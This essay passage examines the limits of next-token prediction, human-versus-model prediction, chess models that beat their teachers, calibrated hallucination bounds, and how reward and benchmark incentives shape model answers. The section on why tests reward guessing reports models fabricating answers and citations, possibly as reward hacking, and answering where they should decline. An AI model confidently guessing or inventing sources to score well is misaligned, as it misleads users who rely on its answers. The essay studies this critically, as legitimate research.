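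A longer prefix is the easiest context to add, and it may reveal circumstances as well as words. Scheibner and colleagues discuss a model in which each document has a fixed hidden property that a reader can infer more precisely from a longer prefix. If this explains why entropy keeps falling as the prefix grows, then text whose hidden property was fully known would have an entropy of less than half a bit per character. That figure would be a first estimate of the entropy for a predictor that knows more than the prefix contains, but it covers only properties that can eventually be inferred from a long text.

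Labeling documents is a more direct test. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address in front of it for most of training made pretraining up to 33 percent faster. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that metadata doesn't lower pretraining loss and that its benefits on other tasks are inconsistent.

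The lack of a lower loss is less surprising if we add up the missing information over a whole document:

total missing information = I(text; Z) ≤ H(Z)

A label can't save more bits than it contains. A label that picks out one of a million equally common sources contains about 20 bits. Over 1,000 tokens, it saves at most 0.02 bits per token, and much of its information may be redundant after the first few sentences. A source label can therefore greatly improve the prediction of an opening line but barely change the average loss.

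The second paper also trained models on artificial grammars, with and without labels that described hidden properties of the text. Models trained with labels were worse than the others at inferring those properties from short prompts, but did about as well with longer ones. A model that is usually given these properties gains less in training from learning to infer them from a few words. The result gives some support to the first view.

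*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* gives a fitted floor of 0.607 for text and 0.403 for multimodal data, but the two cannot be compared because they belong to different training objectives. Measuring how much a picture helps predict text would require scoring the same words with and without it. The same method would work for a sound recording or for everything the speaker had said that week.

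### People against models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. They were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same data. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who guessed for about five hours scored between 26 and 32 percent. These scores are far below the 80 percent that Shannon's subject achieved, mainly because Shannon counted letters, and most letters complete a word that the reader has already recognized.

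Accuracy ignores how confident people are, but nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore showed people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and the other produced by the small version of GPT-2. Participants chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that a given token was the real one. Ratios like these are enough to recover the probability h that a person gives to the real token:

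h(real token) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(real token)], summed over all tokens x

Suppose there were only three tokens, and someone thought the real one was twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Their probability for the real token would be 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 57 percent. For the full vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum in the denominator from a sample of tokens that GPT-2 rated as plausible.

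People also did worse than the small GPT-2 by this measure. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues still think there is reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high. They reject an earlier estimate of 12, which came from extrapolating a curve that related models' perplexity to how human their sentences seemed.

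The comparison also doesn't show that the models understood the pages better. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words, perhaps because people struggle with fragments of words or with rare names. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models may do well because they can store more general knowledge than people. GPT-2 also wrote less coherently than the people it beat at prediction. Writing well requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires a probability for every possible one. The result still matters for the thought experiment, because a human observer would probably underestimate how much a text reveals.

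### What near-perfect accuracy would take

"Near-perfect" often describes how well a model completes tasks. Majumdar compared the best scores on benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models had almost the same score, that score was nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, their scores had also converged, but well below the maximum. But solving a task is different from predicting how somebody else solved it. Programs with different variable names can meet the same specification, so a model could write correct code every time and still often fail to predict a particular programmer's next token.

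We can roughly estimate the limits on token accuracy from the newest floor of 0.46 bits per byte, which is about 2.2 bits per token at 4.79 characters per token. The inequality that limited guesses about the café customer's order applies here too, with k as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 100,000. It limits the ideal text-only predictor to an accuracy of at most 90 percent. The accuracy must also be at least 22 percent, because the most likely token has a probability of at least 2^(−entropy). This range is wide, but it rules out near-perfect accuracy from text alone if the estimate of the floor is about right.

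By the same inequality, a predictor can be right 99 percent of the time only if the remaining entropy is at most 0.25 bits per token. The hidden circumstances would therefore have to supply at least 1.95 of the 2.2 bits per token, or nearly 2,000 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens.

An ordinary description of the situation is much too short to supply the 2,000 bits. Identifying one of 8 billion people takes 33 bits, one minute in a century takes 26, and one square metre of the Earth's surface takes 49. Together, they can save at most 108 bits, unless the predictor has also stored facts about that person and that moment, in which case those facts count as part of the circumstances. Most of the 2,000 bits would have to come from details such as what the writer happened to be thinking of and which of two equally good phrases came to mind first. Given the many causes of a word, a predictor could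 plausibly be nearly certain of it only if it had these details as well.

### Chance and chaos

Even complete knowledge of the present may leave the future open. Suppose a newspaper is about to print six lottery numbers drawn from 49. There are about 14 million possible draws, so before the draw a predictor has 23.7 bits of uncertainty, however much it knows about newspapers. After the draw, the result is one of the circumstances the full predictor knows, so it can get all six numbers right. The same is true of a report of a coin toss or a password that a computer has just generated. "All the circumstances" is therefore incomplete unless we specify a time.

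If a physical process is random in itself, as radioactive decay is according to the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, no earlier information removes the uncertainty. Lottery balls may be different. Their paths could be fully determined by their starting positions and still be unpredictable in practice, because tiny differences grow. If an error doubles in every interval of length T, then after a time t it has grown to

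error(t) = error(0) × 2^(t/T)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Forecasting the weather 20 days ahead as accurately as it can be measured today would require measurements about 1,000 times as precise, and forecasting it 60 days ahead would require them to be about a billion times as precise. A predictor with excellent but imperfect data about today's atmosphere couldn't predict whether someone writing a postcard in two months will start with "It's been raining". The thought experiment can assume perfect precision, which no measurement could achieve, but even that wouldn't be enough if random small-scale events also affect the weather.

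No one knows how much the choice of a word depends on chance. Brains might amplify small random events, or they might average them out. The measured floors don't settle this, because a text-only predictor can't distinguish a random choice from one with a hidden cause.

### When the answer is already in the input

The easiest way to avoid this uncertainty is to give the predictor its information as late as possible. But if the input includes the speaker's brain state just before the word, the speaker has already chosen the word, and the predictor only has to find that choice in the input. Critics can therefore object that the claim about the full predictor is trivial, since it would be right about everything the speaker says because its input contains the speaker's knowledge.

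In his paper, Shannon imagined replacing every letter that his subject had guessed correctly with a dash. A twin of the subject, "mathematically, not just biologically identical", could restore the passage by guessing again, because the twin would make the same guesses in the same places. The twin would predict every guess perfectly without a theory of how the subject thinks. Likewise, a copy of a speaker in exactly the same situation would say the speaker's next word.

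The objection is strong for the last moment before a word, but weaker for earlier moments. Suppose a doctor is about to tell a patient what a scan shows. Half a second before she says "tumour", a predictor that can decode her brain activity needs no medical knowledge. An hour earlier, she hasn't seen the scan. A predictor that has the scan, her training and her habits of speech must work out what the scan shows, whether she will notice it, and how she will put it. A year earlier, the tumour may not exist yet, and whether it will develop may depend partly on chance.

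As the cutoff moves back, the uncertainty about the word can only grow or stay the same. This follows from the data-processing inequality, provided that each complete state influences the word only through later ones. The predictor usually also has more to work out. If the input contains the speaker's evidence but not yet their conclusion, predicting the word requires understanding the subject.

The predictor might simulate the doctor's brain, atom by atom, starting an hour before the word. It would then need to know only physics, and the medical knowledge would again come from her. But the simulation would have to go through the steps from the scan to the diagnosis, which she has already completed by half a second before the word. Whether to call this the predictor's own understanding is partly a matter of definition.

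In a detective novel, a text-only predictor has the evidence but not the conclusion until the detective names the murderer. If the preface has already revealed the name, the predictor can copy it.

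## From predicting speakers to giving true answers

If the doctor misreads the scan, a perfect predictor of her words will give the wrong diagnosis, though it may have worked out the right one. People use language models to get true answers, but training on text rewards a network for predicting what somebody would write. An explanation of what current models can do has to show how such training can lead to true answers.

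### The prompt as evidence about the speaker

Suppose a corpus contains many geography quizzes, each by a single author who also supplies the answers. One question is whether Rome or New York is further north. Rome is, by about one degree, but many people think of New York's winters and get it wrong. Well-informed authors answer "Rome" 95 percent of the time and the others 30 percent. If half the authors are well informed, the ideal text-only predictor gives "Rome" a probability of

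0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625

Now suppose the question is misspelled, with "futher" for "further". Well-informed authors make this mistake in 2 percent of their quizzes and other authors in 8 percent. The probability that the author is well informed drops to 20 percent, and the probability of "Rome" to 43 percent. The predictor may have the latitude of both cities in its weights and still favour New York, because a careless speller is more likely to write it. As with Yudkowsky's careless pupil, the predictor has to predict the author's errors too.

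A prompt therefore contains both a question and evidence about who is answering it. Users can make a correct answer more likely by adding that a geographer wrote the quiz. If nine in ten quizzes with that note have a well-informed author, the probability of "Rome" rises to 0.885. Such notes can't raise it above 0.95, because even the well-informed authors are sometimes wrong.

Real models also copy errors from their training data, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies where this happened. The paper adds that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. One explanation is that post-training settles which kind of speaker the model imitates. A pretrained model has to guess from the prompt whether it is continuing a textbook or a forum argument, whereas a post-trained one usually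 answers as a well-informed assistant, even if the user's message contains spelling mistakes.

### Sutskever's imagined person

If a prompt can select a well-informed speaker, perhaps it can also select one better informed than any real person. Sutskever suggested to Patel that we could do this by asking the network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do.

This doesn't work for the ideal text-only predictor. Its corpus contains plenty of text that follows words like "The wisest woman in the world thought for a moment and said". Novelists, preachers and self-help writers wrote that text, so the best prediction is that the next such passage will be about as wise as they are. This is the same problem as with the newspaper dated 2040. It gets worse as prediction improves, because a better predictor assigns a higher probability to an ordinary person having made up the wise speaker.

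Sutskever must therefore be relying on the trained model to do something that its training never rewarded. Perhaps the network represents how well informed a writer is as a quantity, and a prompt can push that quantity beyond any value in the corpus. This is plausible for the quiz, because better-informed authors answer "Rome" more often, and extending that trend leads to an author who always does.

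Getting a true answer this way is less plausible for a question that nobody can answer. The network would have to extrapolate how insight produces an answer, and seeing many people fail doesn't show what success would look like. Sutskever didn't distinguish between removing the errors that people make and finding what they all missed, though the first is much easier to test.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

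Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran such a test with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, character by character. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They gave the models no ratings or board positions. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

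When the program picking the moves nearly always chose the most probable one, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. Both played better than every player they had learned from, the first by up to 500 points. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The result depended on the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, a program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a perfect predictor then can't beat the best of the players it learned from, because its average result is the average of their results. The proof assumes that all the players contribute equally in every position. At a temperature close to zero, the program always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

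Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10 percent of the time. A program that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it finds it 73 percent of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which is the best one here because the players' mistakes are split among six others.

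The vote also combines what different people know. If three specialists each know one of three subjects perfectly and guess among four options in the other two, each of them is right half the time overall. In every subject, their average prediction gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer about 17 percent, so always picking the most probable answer gets every question right.

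Voting makes things worse when people share a mistake. When 60 percent of players fall into the same trap, the program falls into it every time. In the misspelled quiz, copying the authors' frequencies would give the right answer 43 percent of the time, but always choosing the most probable answer would never be right.

This may be why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 play like players rated 1500 with random blunders added, but that players rated 1500 differ from players rated 2000 in more than random blunders. Consistent with this, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the games used for the third model. But the results could also mean that 1500 is about the limit for networks of this size playing without a board, since the first two models ended up at similar ratings and the third did not get past that level.

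The measured improvement per move was modest. In games played by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent, and the estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40 percent. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning.

The experiment shows that a system trained only to imitate people can outperform them. But it doesn't produce Sutskever's person of great insight, because many players had already found each good move. The extra strength also comes from departing from the prediction, since a program that always plays the best move doesn't accurately imitate players who often miss it.

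### Facts that a calibrated predictor gets wrong

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a model should still make false statements, usually called hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors to copy. This is because some facts are arbitrary. A person who knows the rules for comparing numbers can work out that 2.3 is less than 8.7 without having seen this comparison, but no rule gives a stranger's birthday.

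The argument uses the mathematician Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many kinds of things have turned up exactly once in a sample, many others probably haven't turned up yet. The share of observations whose kind appears only once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

A corpus might contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, with 20 million of them about people who are mentioned only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20 percent of further statements would then be about people who aren't in the corpus. A model that matches the distribution of the text must also produce statements about such people at the same rate. It can only guess their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so almost all of these statements are false.

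In the version by Kalai and colleagues, which covers answers to prompts, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For a calibrated model in the example, the terms are 0.2, 0.005, 0.015 and zero, so at least 18 percent of the answers are false. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model would keep the share to about 20.1 percent, so the bound is tight here. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless.

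The errors in this bound concern people the model has never seen, so the bound would still hold if the model remembered all 20 million of the birthdays that appear once. Those birthdays are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

"Calibrated" also has a special meaning here. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a relatively high probability make up the same share of its output as they do of real text. Training on log loss enforces this, because any mismatch with the real frequencies raises the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because people rarely write that.

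The bound applies to trained models. The ideal text-only predictor would make no false statements in this setting, because it would match the true distribution of text that contains no errors. But the setting includes only questions that have the same answer for every writer. After "My sister's name is", even the ideal predictor would generate a name that is wrong for most of the people who might be writing.

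*Innovation* (2026) explains that the original argument assumes nothing outside the corpus helps to distinguish facts from falsehoods, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry. The evidence for the bound is also mixed. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the strength of the relationship varied greatly with the type of model and the data. When they deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, the models made fewer false statements, as the theory predicts. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models are more likely to make things up about a concept the rarer it is in their training data, and that they treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

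This explanation fits invented references to books and articles less well. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, so few should be missing from a corpus, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor representation in the model, because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers can train a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

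They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the guess at 30 percent now loses 1.8 points on average.

A later version of their paper in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) adds an experiment with four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Each answered 4,326 short factual questions. In a second condition, the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. The published scores imply these results:

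| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but all of them would score lower with it if only right answers counted. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the check improved every model's score. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

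*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that better tests can't solve the problem, because a transformer cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts. The table is evidence against the strong form of this claim. If a model's answers contained no sign of what it doesn't know, comparing two of them would remove right and wrong answers at the same rate. For GPT-5, it removed about one in seven of the right answers and two thirds of the wrong ones. The paper's argument is more convincing for the errors that remain, because the comparison can't catch a mistake the model makes twice.

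*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the incentive by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model rewarded only for correct numerical answers to school maths problems later also answered in tests with tools when it should have declined.

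None of this shows how much of the problem is due to incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues blame both inability and incentives but have no experiment that separates them. It proposes comparing questions about obscure sources that exist with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either, but the honest responses would differ.

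### What post-training, reasoning and tools add

GPT-4 offers the clearest comparison of a model before and after post-training. According to OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated in the ordinary sense on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its probabilities closely matched its accuracy. After reinforcement learning, they matched less well. Learning to predict text had given the network useful information about its own uncertainty, and its probabilities reflected less of that information after training for other goals.

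Writing out intermediate steps can also help a model give true answers. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A network receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so its input doesn't directly show the individual letters. Once the model writes them out, they are part of the prefix and each further step is easy. Sutskever had told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at reasoning in several steps in their heads but quite good when they could think out loud.

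The network still outputs the written steps one token at a time, as in next-token prediction. But people rarely publish text that spells out "DEEPSEEK" and counts the Ds. Rewards for right answers can teach a model to write such steps when they help, whether or not a human author would have.

Search and tools add facts to the input, as Corielli stressed. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is hard for a network to store but easy for a search engine to find. If a model gives the right date after a search, that shows it can use a document but reveals little about what it learned from its training text.

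### Whether rewards add abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out those it acquired in pretraining. The usual test is to give the pretrained model many attempts at the same problem. Suppose the pretrained model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, and after reinforcement learning it succeeds 80 percent of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the pretrained model would have a 99 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, so in this case the training has made an existing ability reliable.

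The answer is less clear for long solutions. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It would find the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 98 percent, the model finds the proof about 67 percent of the time. The pretrained model could already do each step, so whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts we allow it.

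Rewards can create abilities in some settings, as they did when AlphaZero learned through self-play. Its games had simple rules, and even random play sometimes wins them. But a network that picks tokens at random would almost never earn a reward for a proof. Pretraining makes good attempts common enough for rewards to strengthen them. Reinforcement learning on language therefore depends on prediction, even when it takes a model further than prediction alone would.

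### New results in mathematics

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, November 2026) mentions two recent results to which frontier models contributed. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The other is a construction of a three-dimensional flow that breaks down after a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion.

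The first is easier to explain. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a function is built from polynomials and a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant, then other polynomials can reverse the function. A counterexample is a function that meets these conditions but can't be reversed, for instance because it gives the same output for two different inputs. Anyone who has the function and the two inputs can check this with ordinary algebra, but finding such a function is hard, as with Yudkowsky's list of primes.

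A system that only predicted mathematical text well would have been poorly suited to finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Before 2026, every claimed counterexample was mistaken, so the best prediction after "Here is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture:" was another mistaken one. To produce a correct one, a system has to aim for correct text rather than typical text. Post-training on problems with checkable answers pushes models toward this, and long written reasoning lets them try and reject candidates. Uzunoglu and colleagues say that the models "contributed", so the mathematicians involved may have done part of the work too.

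The main part of their paper explains why checking matters so much. They extend the argument about birthdays to statements that the known facts make plausible without settling, such as a formula for a new material. If a share γ of the plausible statements a model produces is true, then

discoveries / falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

When γ is one tenth, the model produces nine falsehoods for every discovery. Its answers are unreliable on their own, but people can use it to make discoveries if they have an easy and dependable way to check them.

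They also trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences that would have given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. So the kind of data that Kalai and Vempala had linked to false statements also seems to help models make discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

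### Rival explanations of what models can do

The thought experiment suggests that models are capable because predicting text forces them to infer its hidden causes. At least three other explanations compete with this one. Models may remember a great deal, they may combine pieces of knowledge that no single writer had all of, or they may get their abilities from training on rewarded tasks.

Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong but often get rare facts wrong. Memory explains this pattern well, and it would be hard to explain if models mostly inferred their answers. But memory alone can't account for conversation, since most prompts are new. Rothschild (2024) notes in *Language and Thought* that even choosing which remembered passage fits a new question takes some inference.

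People probably underrate how much a model can gain by combining what different writers know. The three specialists show that a majority vote can be right in every subject even if no member of the group is. A model trained on the whole web draws on text by far more specialists than any person could read, so it could outperform each of them without producing an original idea. The chess models are the best direct evidence for this, but they also show its limit, since a vote can't select a move that no player considered.

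Researchers have found strong evidence that language models infer hidden causes in the cases they have tested, such as identifying anonymous reviewers and cities referred to by made-up names. Those inferences also required a great deal of memory. The results show that training on text produces such abilities, but not how much these abilities contribute to tasks like writing a working program.

Models have come furthest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Training on rewarded tasks explains this best. If ability came mainly from predicting text, there would be no obvious reason for progress to be fastest in these fields. But these fields also have better tests, which make progress easier to see.

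Rothschild offers an explanation that reverses the second view. As of 2024, he argues, only systems trained extensively on natural language could reason across many subjects, while networks trained on video or games could not. He thinks this is because language leaves so much out. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. People describe the facts they care about and omit the rest, so a network that predicts text can devote its computation to what matters to them. On this account, a reasoner is better off without most of the details about hidden circumstances that the full predictor would have.

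Text has another advantage that could explain the same observation. It contains many examples of people reasoning from one statement to the next, which a network can learn to continue, whereas a video of someone thinking shows almost none of their reasoning. To separate the two explanations, one could train networks on equally compressed descriptions of events that contain no arguments. If Rothschild is right, these networks should still learn to reason about a wide range of subjects.
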